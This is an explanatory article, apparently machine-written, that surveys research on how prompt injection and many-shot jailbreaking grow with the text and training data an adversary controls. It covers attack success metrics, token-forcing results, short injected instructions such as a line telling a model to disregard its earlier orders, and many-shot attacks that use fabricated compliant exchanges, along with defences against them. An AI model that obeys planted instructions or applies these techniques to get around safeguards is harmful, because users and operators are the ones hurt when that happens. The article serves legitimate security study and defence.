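# How prompt injection risk grows with the text and training data an adversary controls

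## Prompt injection and the ways to measure an adversary's control

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. An attacker who controls part of the text the model reads puts an instruction there, and the model follows it, although neither the user nor the company running the software asked for it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats that sentence as an instruction, although the developers meant the CV as material to judge.

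An adversary is anyone who can write some of the text that a model reads or learns from, and who wants the model to act against its user or operator. The payload is the instruction or action the adversary wants the model to carry out. The harm an adversary can do depends partly on how much of the text they can write, which can be measured in several ways.

### Tokens, context windows and training

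A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. 100 tokens come to roughly 75 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It has to fit the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any fetched documents and the model's own reply so far. Early windows held a few thousand tokens. Some now hold a million, which is enough for whole books and for a lot of text written by strangers.

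Suppose an online shop's assistant summarises 100 product reviews of about 100 tokens each, so the input is about 10,000 tokens, ignoring the few dozen tokens of instructions. The adversary writes one review, which is 1% of the input, and the payload is a summary that steers shoppers to a rival's product. The review is prompt injection if it addresses the model and thereby controls how the summary describes all the other reviews. A fake review that only lies about the product is not prompt injection, since a sound summary would count it as one opinion in a hundred.

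An adversary could also tamper with the data used at any stage of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to favour the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and developers reinforce whatever earned a high score. Preference training often uses reinforcement learning too, so the last two stages overlap. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), considers attacks on training data hard to mount in practice because they require control over the training process, but it lists real cases, including attackers who sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's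 spam filter.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish three attacks by who attacks whom. In jailbreaking, the user tries to get around restrictions that the model's creator imposed, such as a refusal to explain how to make a weapon. In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the application's developer. For example, a customer might get a shop's AI assistant to ignore its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a source of data that feeds into the model, and the victim is usually the user. The hostile review is an indirect injection. Usage varies, and NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks.

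The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection affects how we measure an adversary's control. A jailbreaker can write nearly everything in the conversation and retry as often as the service allows, while someone who plants an injection in a review controls only one of the hundred reviews being summarized and may never see the summary.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the attack formally. Let *s* be the instruction for the user's task, *x* the data for it, and *f* the model. Without an attack, the application returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ joins two texts end to end. The adversary replaces *x* with altered data *x′*, and the attack succeeds if the new output, *f*(*s* ⊕ *x′*), accomplishes the adversary's task instead of the user's. In the simplest version, *x′* is *x* followed by the adversary's instruction.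 Liu and colleagues assume that the adversary can change the data but not *s*. They also assume that the model itself is intact, which is no longer true if the adversary has poisoned its training data.

Whether a sentence is an injection depends on its context, so it cannot be determined from the text alone. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe a document that contains an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user wanted a summary of the document, but is obeying a legitimate command if the user told it to follow the document's instructions.

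### Why data can act as instructions

A model writes its answer one token at a time, producing each token by weighting all the earlier ones through an operation called attention. It learns how to weight them in training, and nothing in the program sets the weight of a customer's review to zero when the model works out what to do. Anwar and colleagues write that the input has no robust privilege levels, so any input token, whether from the system prompt, the user or a retrieved page, can in principle influence all the output tokens.

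Chat applications wrap the system prompt and the user's message in special markers, and developers train the model to give some parts of the input more authority than others. But the markers are also tokens, and their influence is learned like that of any other token. Anwar and colleagues discuss training models never to execute anything that follows a "data" tag, but doubt that this behaviour would generalise reliably.

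David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fixed that problem by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. An attacker therefore gains nothing by supplying more hostile data. Language models give no such guarantee, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix, though Anwar and colleagues leave the question open. The amount of text an adversary writes may therefore matter, and finding out how much requires experiments.

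Some of the influence is visible inside a model. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, used a tool that scores, from 0 to 1, how much attention stays on the original instruction. On Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, the average score was 0.63 to 0.69 without an attack and 0.36 to 0.51 with one. Cui and colleagues think this shift explains why attacks work, but their figures only partly support that. Elaborate attack wordings lowered the score most, to about 0.36 to 0.38, but succeeded less often than plain wordings, which lowered it to 0.47 to 0.51.

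### Five quantities

The length of the injected text is the number of tokens the adversary places in one input, including any padding or examples. In the shop, it is 100 tokens. Length limits what the adversary can include, and attacks that rely on many examples need long injected text.

The adversary's share is that number divided by all the tokens in the input, here 1%.

Position is where the injected text sits, such as in the first review, the fiftieth or the last. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested injected instructions in scientific papers graded by language models. An instruction at the bottom of the paper worked substantially better than one at the top, a quarter of the way down or in the middle. Repeating the instruction increased the injected text's length and share of the input but did not steadily raise its success rate. The instruction's wording affected success more than its position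 or the number of repetitions.

The number of attempts is how many times the adversary can try an injection, with the same text or a revised one. An adversary can edit the review after seeing a summary. If a shop generates a new summary for each visitor, the adversary also gets another attempt with each visit, even without changing the review.

The number of poisoned documents measures an adversary's control over the training data. A poisoned document is one the adversary wrote to change what the model learns, perhaps to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when some trigger is present. The poison rate measures the same control as a proportion, dividing poisoned tokens by all training tokens. If a developer included the hostile review, which is 100 tokens long, in a training set of a trillion tokens, there would be one poisoned document and a poison rate of one in ten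 billion.

The length of the injected text and the adversary's share of the input can move in opposite directions. In the shop example, the adversary writes 100 tokens, which make up 1% of the input. In a translation tool where a 50-token instruction from the operator precedes a 50-token message from a stranger, the adversary writes half as many tokens but controls 50% of the input. "More control" therefore has no single meaning, and a defence that caps one quantity may not limit the other.

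Existing classifications help little in measuring an adversary's control. Chang and colleagues propose nine dimensions, including whether the user can see the injection, whether it takes effect only when a condition is met and whether its source counts as trusted. The nine do not include length, share or position. The closest is fragmentation, which is whether the attack arrives whole or in pieces spread over several inputs.

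### The attack success rate and its limits

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of attacked inputs on which the model does what the adversary wanted. If the shop's assistant promotes the rival in 30 of 200 attacked summaries, the ASR is 15%. Some of those 30 summaries might have promoted the rival without an attack, since honest reviewers also mention rival products. *LongPIBench* (2026) therefore includes a baseline without any injection. In one of its paper-reviewing tests, the output met the attacker's goal in 3% of cases without an attack and 100% of cases with one.

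An ASR depends heavily on how the test is designed. Cui and colleagues crossed 37 target tasks with 185 payloads and 21 attack wordings, giving 143,745 combinations. Thirty of the target tasks used system prompts from real custom versions of ChatGPT, and seven were standard research tasks such as spam detection. Model providers' usage policies permitted some of the payloads and prohibited the rest. Some attack wordings were plain and others were elaborate, mostly jailbreaks. The table gives the ASR in percent for three models.

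| Target task | Payload | Wording | Llama3-8B | Mixtral-8×22B | GPT-4o-mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world | Permitted | Plain | 71.50 | 73.57 | 41.94 | 62.34 |
| Real-world | Permitted | Elaborate | 46.43 | 53.34 | 28.44 | 42.74 |
| Real-world | Prohibited | Plain | 20.13 | 19.00 | 12.96 | 17.36 |
| Real-world | Prohibited | Elaborate | 12.55 | 13.06 | 8.02 | 11.21 |
| Laboratory | Permitted | Plain | 33.65 | 58.84 | 18.04 | 36.84 |
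| Laboratory | Permitted | Elaborate | 14.80 | 31.47 | 7.84 | 18.04 |
| Laboratory | Prohibited | Plain | 10.53 | 14.00 | 4.27 | 9.60 |
| Laboratory | Prohibited | Elaborate | 3.79 | 7.49 | 2.78 | 4.68 |

The mean falls from 62.34% in the top row to 4.68% in the bottom row, a thirteenfold range, with the same three models in every row. A paper that tested only the top row would make prompt injection look far more dangerous than a paper that tested only the bottom one. The models are old, but a check on the newer GPT-5-mini gave the same ordering for each of the three factors.

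Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack, so the same success rate can mean different things. Cui and colleagues count an attack as successful if the output is relevant to the payload and is not a refusal. *AttackEval* (2026) counts a prompt as successful if it gets past the defence and reaches the model, regardless of how the model responds.

The measured ASR also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether each attempt worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected ASR as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the fraction of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the fraction of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both.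 If the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the first system, the measured ASR is 46%. If it recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures on the second, the measured ASR is 60%. The second system looks clearly worse only because the judge makes different errors on it.

A stronger attack can reverse the safety ranking of two models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents across 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Sonnet 5, so GPT-5.5 looked safer. When the attacker could revise the text over up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and 30.66% for Sonnet 5.

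ASR also depends on how a study counts repeated tries, and the clearest evidence for this comes from jailbreaking. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a claim that one jailbreak method, with an ASR of 89%, beat another with 31%. The first figure came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, the second from a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes the opposite choice, counting a prompt only if it succeeds repeatedly, which can sharply lower the ASR of the same attack. If an attack works half the time, ten independent tries have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one success and a 0.1% chance of producing ten.

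Comparisons within one study that hold the model, task, payload, judge and number of attempts fixed avoid most of these problems, but two factors can still change together. The real-world system prompts that Cui and colleagues used were on average several times longer than the laboratory ones, so the same injected text made up a smaller share of the input, yet attacks succeeded more often. Cui and colleagues attribute this to how open-ended the tasks were. Attacks succeeded 63.24% of the time against a virtual-companion chatbot and 5.95% of the time against a spam filter that may only answer "spam" or "not spam". This explanation is plausible, but if the task affects success, their data cannot isolate the effect of the injected text's share of the input. Isolating it would require adding harmless text around the same injected text while keeping the task the same.

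## How little text an injected instruction needs

If an adversary can do more harm by writing more, an operator can reduce the risk by limiting how much text strangers can submit. The online shop could lower its review limit from 100 tokens to 30. Whether that would help depends on how the adversary gains control of the model.

An adversary can force an output by searching for a string of tokens that makes the model produce exactly that output. The string often looks like gibberish because it works through the arithmetic inside the model and doesn't have to mean anything. The adversary can also instruct the model by writing a sentence that asks for something, which the model then carries out. For example, a review might tell the model to recommend a rival's product. The adversary doesn't choose the words of the recommendation and rarely needs to.

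### Forcing an exact output

Forcing longer outputs requires more injected text, as a counting argument shows. Let *V* be the number of different tokens in the model's vocabulary, often about 50,000. With *a* injected tokens, the adversary can write *V*ᵃ different texts. If the rest of the input is fixed and the model always picks its most likely next token, each text leads to exactly one output, so the adversary can choose among at most *V*ᵃ outputs. There are *V*ᵗ possible outputs of *t* tokens, so an adversary who wants to be able to force any of them needs at least as many injected tokens as output tokens.

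The measured price is higher. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, mostly studied attacks on activations, which are the lists of numbers that a model computes from each token and then works on. Fort took a context of random tokens and a random target text, and let an optimiser adjust the activations of the first *a* tokens until the model's most likely continuation was exactly the target. Short targets usually succeeded and long ones usually failed. Fort defined *t*ₘₐₓ as the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%, and found that it grew in a straight line with *a*:

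*t*ₘₐₓ = κ*a*

The constant κ is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate for each token whose activations they control. It was about 24 for Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and about 128 for the larger Pythia-1.4B.

A fuller version of the law is *t*ₘₐₓ = κ*fa*/*n*, where *f* is the fraction of the numbers in each activation that the attacker can change, and *n* is the number of contexts in which the same change has to work. *n* matters for prompt injection because someone who plants text on a web page doesn't know what else the model will read with it. Under the law, a change that has to work in eight contexts can force only an eighth as many tokens in each. But each of Fort's contexts had its own target, so forcing the same output in all of them might be easier.

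To compare models, Fort converted κ into an "attack resistance" χ, the number of input bits an attacker must control to determine one output bit:

χ = *dp* / (κ log₂ *V*)

Each token's activation consists of *d* numbers of *p* bits each, so the attacker controls *dp* bits per token. Specifying one output token takes log₂ *V* bits, or about 15.6 for a vocabulary of 50,000. For Pythia-70M, *d* is 512 and *p* is 16, so the attacker controls 8,192 bits. Those bits determine 24.2 output tokens, or about 378 bits, so χ is 8,192 / 378, or about 21.7. Fort's headline range for χ is about 16 to 25, which roughly covers the five Pythia models, but three other small models were more resistant, with values of 27, 29 and 49.

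Suppose χ is 20 and also applies to ordinary text. Input and output tokens come from the same vocabulary, so each carries 15.6 bits. Forcing one output token then takes 20 × 15.6 = 312 bits of input, or 20 injected tokens. The 100-token review could force five tokens of the shop's summary, and forcing a ten-token sentence would take 200 injected tokens.

Fort also tested this on Pythia-70M by replacing tokens at the start of a 40-token context. The search tried every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn and kept the best. Reaching a 50% success rate took 11.7 injected tokens for a target of one token, 16.7 for two and 33.4 for four. That is about eight injected tokens per forced token, less than half as many as in the example. Fort thinks tokens are more efficient than activations, bit for bit, because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary activations. The search never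 revised earlier choices, so a better search might find shorter strings.

Attacks on activations are still far stronger for each position the attacker controls. An attacker who chooses a token from a list of 50,000 controls 15.6 bits. One who sets the activations at the same position controls 8,192 bits, and most of those settings don't correspond to any token. On Fort's theory, the activation attack should therefore be about 500 times stronger per position, but the measured ratio was about 200.

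A person who writes a review or a web page supplies only tokens, and that restriction is a considerable protection. Fort points out that it is weaker in some models that accept images, which insert the encoded image among the text activations, and in some retrieval systems, which insert encoded documents in the same way.

Altered activations can force an output even when other text separates them from it. With up to 100 random tokens in between, κ for Pythia-70M did not visibly fall. Beyond that, it declined logarithmically with the context's length, and at 2,000 tokens it was still about 8. All of these measurements come from models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, none of them chat assistants, so the exact figures may not apply to current products.

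### Which outputs a short prompt can reach

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system, to language models. It treats the model as the system and the prompt as the control signal. Let *x*₀ be the text that the controller cannot change. The reachable set under *k* control tokens contains every output that some prompt of at most *k* tokens, combined with *x*₀, makes the model produce. An output belongs to the set even if such a prompt is hard to find. The set never shrinks as *k* increases, because a higher limit still allows all the shorter prompts.

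Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit on this set for a single layer of attention. Without any control tokens, the layer computes some output vector for each fixed token. Let *E*ᵢ be the part of the *i*th vector that points away from the desired output (formally, the part perpendicular to it). The control tokens have to cancel *E*ᵢ, and they cannot do so if

‖*E*ᵢ‖ > *k*γᵢ

for any fixed token *i*. The factor γᵢ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest allowed size of the control vectors. The right-hand side is linear in *k*, so doubling the number of control tokens doubles the largest misalignment that the bound allows them to correct.

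The denominator of γᵢ in the bound is a sum with one positive term for each fixed token. If those terms are of similar size and nothing else changes, doubling the fixed text halves γᵢ. The limit then depends on the ratio of the adversary's control tokens to fixed tokens, so 20 control tokens among 200 fixed ones have the same limit as 10 among 100.

This is an upper bound, so it rules out some outputs but doesn't show that any others are possible. It also covers only one layer, while a full model has dozens, with other operations between them. Each layer passes its altered vectors to the next, which gives the control tokens many more chances to affect the output. Bhargava and colleagues leave extending the result to complete layer blocks as an open problem. The bound also concerns exact internal vectors, while an adversary only needs the right token to rank highest, and many different vectors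 produce the same token. The theorem therefore gives no minimum length for an attack on a real assistant.

Bhargava and colleagues took Wikipedia excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens, placed up to ten optimised tokens in front, and tried to make one chosen token the most likely to come next. On Falcon-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, they succeeded for 97% of targets when the target was the token that actually came next in the excerpt. The rate was 89% for targets drawn from the 75 tokens the model already ranked most likely, and 46% for targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary. Success did not depend only on how likely a token was beforehand, and four or fewer added tokens were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. The true rates may be higher, because the search may have missed prompts that work.

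The 46% agrees well with Fort's result. Ten tokens forced slightly under half of the random targets on Falcon-7b, and 11.7 tokens forced half of them on a model a hundred times smaller. In both studies, forcing one arbitrary token took about ten tokens.

Forcing an output is easy enough to matter when the output is a one-word verdict. An adversary attacking a spam filter needs only one particular answer, which is already fairly likely. Forcing a long exact text, such as a web address followed by a paragraph of false product claims, is difficult. Bhargava and colleagues did not test targets longer than one token.

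### Why an instruction costs less

An instruction needs much less text because the model supplies most of the information in the output. A ten-word request for a glowing product description might produce 200 tokens. Such a short request doesn't let the adversary choose the exact wording, but a huge number of different descriptions would serve the purpose equally well. An adversary who needs exact wording can include the text and ask the model to copy it. If the model obeys, this takes about one injected token per output token, plus the request, which is close to the minimum from the counting argument and well below the eight that Fort measured.

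Models in 2023 often followed short injected instructions. Liu and colleagues took seven ordinary language tasks, such as summarising and spam detection, and paired each as the user's task with each as the adversary's task, for 49 combinations. Their injected instructions were 13 to 34 words long, followed by the data for the adversary's task. The shortest, which asked the model to classify the sentiment of a text as positive or negative, almost completely displaced the user's task on GPT-4. With a few words of framing added, GPT-4 got 90% to 97% of the injected sentiment questions right, depending on the user's task, compared with 94% when asked directly.

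Adding framing improved the attack slightly. On Google's PaLM 2, the plain instruction scored an average of 0.62 on the adversary's tasks. A single special character before the instruction raised the score to 0.64, a sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier orders raised it to 0.65, and a fake answer to the user's task raised it to 0.66. Combining all three raised it to 0.71. These scores measure how well the model performed the injected task, so they are not strictly success rates. The additions changed the text's content as well as its length.

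Longer instructions did not work better than the shortest one. Liu and colleagues also scored how closely the model's answer under attack matched its answer when given the injected task alone, with 1 as a perfect match. Averaged over all models and user tasks, the score was 0.90 for the 13-word sentiment instruction, 0.77 for a 34-word instruction to detect hateful messages and 0.67 for a 16-word request for a summary. These figures do not isolate the effect of length, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Liu and colleagues suspect that sentiment analysis is easier to inject because it is an easier task.

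Larger models tended to be more vulnerable in the same study, with a correlation of 0.63 between model size and the attack's average score across the ten models tested. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because larger models are better at following instructions. If they are right, the same ability that makes a model useful also makes short injections effective, unless developers train the model to recognize whose instructions to follow.

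### Whether repetition adds anything

An adversary who has enough space could write the same instruction several times. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and Akhil P, 2026) tested this on Laya, an open encoder model with 421 million parameters. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Unlike a chat assistant, it writes no text, so an attacker can only shift probability towards one of the listed options.

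Khan and Akhil P inserted a short fake model reply naming the option the attacker wanted, and repeated it up to eight times. They tested the public model and their own fine-tuned version, whose training data included 109 examples of written injections. The table gives the percentage of items on which the model chose the attacker's option, counting only items it answered correctly without an attack.

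| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released Laya | 51 | 49 | 43 | 44 |
| Fine-tuned Laya | 30 | 25 | 21 | 18 |

Repeating the injected sentence weakened the attack, although Khan and Akhil P had predicted the opposite. They suggest that a repeated sentence looks more like noise than content, but they did not test this. Moving a single copy had a larger effect than repeating it. The success rate on the released model was 35% with the sentence at the start of the text, 46% in the middle and 51% at the end. On the fine-tuned model, the rates were 12%, 24% and 30%.

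The content of the injected text mattered more than its length. With the released model, just the name of the option the attacker wanted, usually a word or two, succeeded on 22% of items. A command that named no option succeeded on only 5%, even though it was longer. Format also mattered. One fake reply written as a block of code succeeded on 86% of items, while another written as a chat transcript succeeded on 36%.

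Long injected text did help when it came before the real text. In that position, 300 words that repeatedly named the wanted option and quoted its description succeeded on 50% of items, compared with 14% when they came after the real text. Laya reads at most 512 tokens, and 300 words fill most of that limit. Khan and Akhil P note that the injected words may have pushed part of the real text past the limit, in which case the attack benefited from removing competing text.

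They make no claim about models that write text, which may respond to repetition differently from models that only pick options. But *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tested models that write text and also found no steady gain from repetition. Neither result supports the idea that an adversary gains in proportion to the number of copies.

### Evidence from newer models

The closest test of injected length on recent models is in *Divide and Inject* (2026), which attacked agents (models that use tools to act on a user's behalf). One of its attacks includes filler text, and the experiment compared versions with 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens of filler. Average success was highest at 8,000 tokens, though the effect of length varied with the agent's environment and the attacker's goal. Even the shortest version contained 2,000 tokens of filler, so the experiment did not test how short an injection can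 be and still work.

*Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (2025) covers much shorter prompts, including both injections and jailbreaks. Success was highest, at 80.3%, for prompts of 101 to 150 tokens and slightly lower for longer ones. These differences may partly reflect technique, since an elaborate role-play needs more words than a blunt command. The comparison does not separate the effect of technique from that of length, so it does not establish an ideal length.

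Optimising an injection does not necessarily make it longer. In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), an automated attacker learned to improve a fixed template. One learned version compressed the template, while another added a claim to speak for a security team. The paper also tested an injection against GPT-5.4 in 15 files of different lengths. It succeeded slightly less often in longer files, but the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.22). With only 15 files, the test could have missed a moderate effect of the surrounding text.

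A short injected instruction can work but may still fail most of the time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on web pages containing injections. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when the page was given as plain text, 1.1% as HTML and 0.2% as the raw server response. The rates differed partly because models often failed to produce any usable output from the messier formats. All three rates are far below those of 2023, although the tasks and injections differ too much for a direct comparison. A model may ignore a short instruction because it has learned not to follow instructions in web pages, in which case a longer one may not work any better.

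A limit of 30 tokens per review would therefore restrict attacks on the shop that force exact output much more than attacks that give the model an instruction. Fort found that an attacker needs eight tokens to force each exact token of output, so a 30-token review could force only three or four tokens of the summary. The limit would still leave room for a 13-word instruction, which was long enough to displace the user's task on GPT-4. Among instruction attacks, the main exception is the kind that fills the input with worked examples for the model to imitate, because its strength grows with the number of examples according to a power law. For ordinary instructions, there is only weak evidence that extra length helps, and even less evidence that a short text is safe.

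## Attacks that grow stronger with the number of examples

Language models can pick up a task from examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. If the input lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually translate that word. In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect disappears when the examples are removed. Researchers call each example, a question with its answer, a shot. More shots usually make the model better at the task.

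The same ability can bring back behaviour that developers tried to train out of a model. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how this effect depends on the number of examples.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

The attacker collects hundreds of invented exchanges in which a user asks for something forbidden and an assistant complies. Anil and colleagues used a model without safety training to write the exchanges. The attacker shuffles them, formats them as an earlier conversation with the target model, adds the question they want answered, and sends everything as one input. The target model tends to continue the pattern by complying. The attack became practical in 2023, when the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to millions.

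Anil and colleagues used three kinds of test: harmful requests, for example about weapons or disinformation; yes/no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy; and harmless questions, with examples in which the assistant insulted the user. On Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, five shots had no effect and 256 shots worked consistently, on tasks ranging from insults to violent and deceitful content. On the harmful requests, the success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens, the longest attack they tried. On the yes/no questions, about 128 shots were enough for all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B).

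The examples did not have to match the final question, but they had to be varied. When the final question asked for help with deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every harmful topic except deception worked as well as examples of deception. An attacker can therefore use the method to get information they could not have written into an example.

### The power law

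Success rates say little about short attacks, because a rate of zero in a few hundred tries could hide a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They took the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0 for a certain answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely, and averaged it over many questions. With *n* shots, the average *L* followed

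*L*(*n*) = *Cn*⁻ᵅ + *K*

With one shot, *L* is *C* + *K*, so *C* sets the starting level. The exponent α measures how fast the model learns from the examples. As *n* grows, *L* falls toward a floor of *K*. If *K* is 0, plotting *L* against *n* with both axes logarithmic gives a straight line, where *C* sets the height and α sets the steepness.

As an illustration, suppose *C* is 10, α is 0.5 and *K* is 0. Doubling *n* then multiplies *L* by 2⁻⁰·⁵, or about 0.71, whatever the starting number of shots. Going from one shot to two lowers *L* from 10 to 7.1, which raises the typical probability of the harmful answer from 0.005% to 0.09%. Going from 64 shots to 128 lowers *L* from 1.25 to 0.88 and raises the probability from 29% to 41%. The early doublings multiply the probability many times over but leave it too small to produce a visible success, so an attack can look harmless at five shots and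 work at 256.

The law does not directly give an attack success rate. A long harmful answer can be worded in so many ways that any one wording stays improbable even when the model almost always complies.

Anil and colleagues found the same type of curve on ordinary tasks such as trivia and logic questions. They take this as evidence that the attack works through the same mechanism as in-context learning. If so, it could be hard to remove the vulnerability without damaging a useful ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples.

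### Why training delayed the attack

Standard safety training, through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but left the slope about the same. Anil and colleagues then tried training specifically against the attack. They fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to attacks of up to ten shots and tested it on attacks of up to 30. Separately, they used reinforcement learning to penalise harmful replies to such attacks. Both methods made a harmful answer less likely when there were no examples, but adding examples still raised its probability about as fast as before.

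In the illustration above, *L* reaches 1.25 at 64 shots. If training doubles *C* to 20, the attacker needs 256 shots to reach the same level, which is impossible in a context window that holds only 100 shots but easy in one that holds 1,000. If training instead halved α to 0.25, the attacker would need 4,096 shots, and with α at 0 extra examples would not help at all. Anil and colleagues therefore want defences that lower the slope or raise the floor *K*. Combining the examples with another jailbreak made the attack work with fewer shots, so attackers can also undo some of the delay.

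*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the unchanged slope. It treats the model as assigning probabilities to several hypotheses about what kind of text it is continuing. Each hypothesis has a starting probability, called the prior, and each example shifts the odds towards whichever hypothesis predicted it better. Suppose the odds of "this assistant complies" start at one to a million, and each example is twice as likely under that hypothesis as under "this assistant refuses". Each example then doubles the odds, so 20 examples make them about even. Training that cuts the starting odds by a factor of a thousand raises the number needed only to about 30.

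Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developers trained it as an assistant. They concluded that the training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but did not make the behaviour harder for the model to learn from examples. They also compared their Bayesian formula with the power law on small models trained on artificial data, fitting each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicting the rest. The normalised error was 0.049 for the Bayesian formula and 0.062 for the power law. The two fitted complete curves about equally well, so the exact shape of the law is less certain than the fact that more examples help the attacker.

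Anil and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt, and one of them helped more than training did. They tested both against attacks that used 205 examples and asked for help with deception. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 61% of the time. Putting sample refusals before the attack lowered the success rate only to 54%, but putting written warnings before and after the attack lowered it to 2%. They did not measure how the warnings affect ordinary use.

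### A defence that flattened the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that fine-tuning the model can lower the slope. The defence has two parts. The operator strips from the user's text the special markers that show whose turn it is, so an attacker has to mark the invented turns with made-up labels. The developer also fine-tunes the model on about 4,000 conversations, in which attacks end with a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of these attacks use made-up labels.

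The table gives the percentage of inappropriate replies to the longest attacks tested, averaged over two AI judges. These attacks had 28 shots in the third harmful set and 48 in the other sets.

| Test set | Original model, real markers | Original model, made-up labels | Fine-tuned model, real markers | Fine-tuned model, made-up labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
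| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Stripping the markers was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model often failed to recognise made-up labels as conversation turns, and that a larger model would recognise them more often. Results from Anil and colleagues support this. On Claude 2.0, swapping, translating or replacing the labels changed the intercept but had little effect on the slope, and if anything made the attack stronger.

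The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned a number-pattern task from examples just as well. However, the judges preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations, by 53% to about 20% on one set. Ackerman and Panickssery's training included made-up labels, which they think is why it worked where the earlier attempt failed.

The main uncertainty is whether the defence holds for longer inputs. Ackerman and Panickssery kept their inputs within 8,192 tokens, although Llama 3.1 can take up to 128,000. On the first harmful set, the slope became flatter but did not reach zero, and they estimate that attacks would begin to work again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is about four times the limit in their experiments, but well within the model's limit. For that set, the defence may not prevent attacks but only make them need many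 more shots.

### Whether the examples or the length does the harm

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the input matters more than the content of the examples, which challenges the assumption above that the model learns from that content. They attacked Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. When they filled the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges, the success rate changed with the number of tokens, not the number of exchanges. Harmless exchanges worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. On those models, meaningless text and a single repeated exchange also matched or beat varied harmful examples.

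Success did not always increase with length, either. It typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, a dip that a smooth power law would not produce.

In the main experiments by Kim and colleagues, every input began with a malicious role-play instruction. When they replaced it with a harmless instruction, the models resisted until the input approached its maximum length. So the filler may have weakened the effect of the training that would otherwise make the model refuse the opening instruction. The basic attack by Anil and colleagues had no such instruction, so the examples had to convey what the attacker wanted. In their tests, examples about discrimination failed to get help with deception, which is hard to explain if only length matters.

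Kim and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B from before its assistant training. Harmful examples made that model more vulnerable and harmless ones did not, as the in-context learning account predicts. The trained version was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so that training may have countered the pattern of harmful examples without addressing the effect of length. The success rates are based on 50 questions, so small differences between types of filler mean little.

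Both mechanisms may be real. A detector that looks for long runs of harmful exchanges could catch the attack that Anil and colleagues describe, but it would miss an attack that uses pages of dummy text.

### Models that reason before answering
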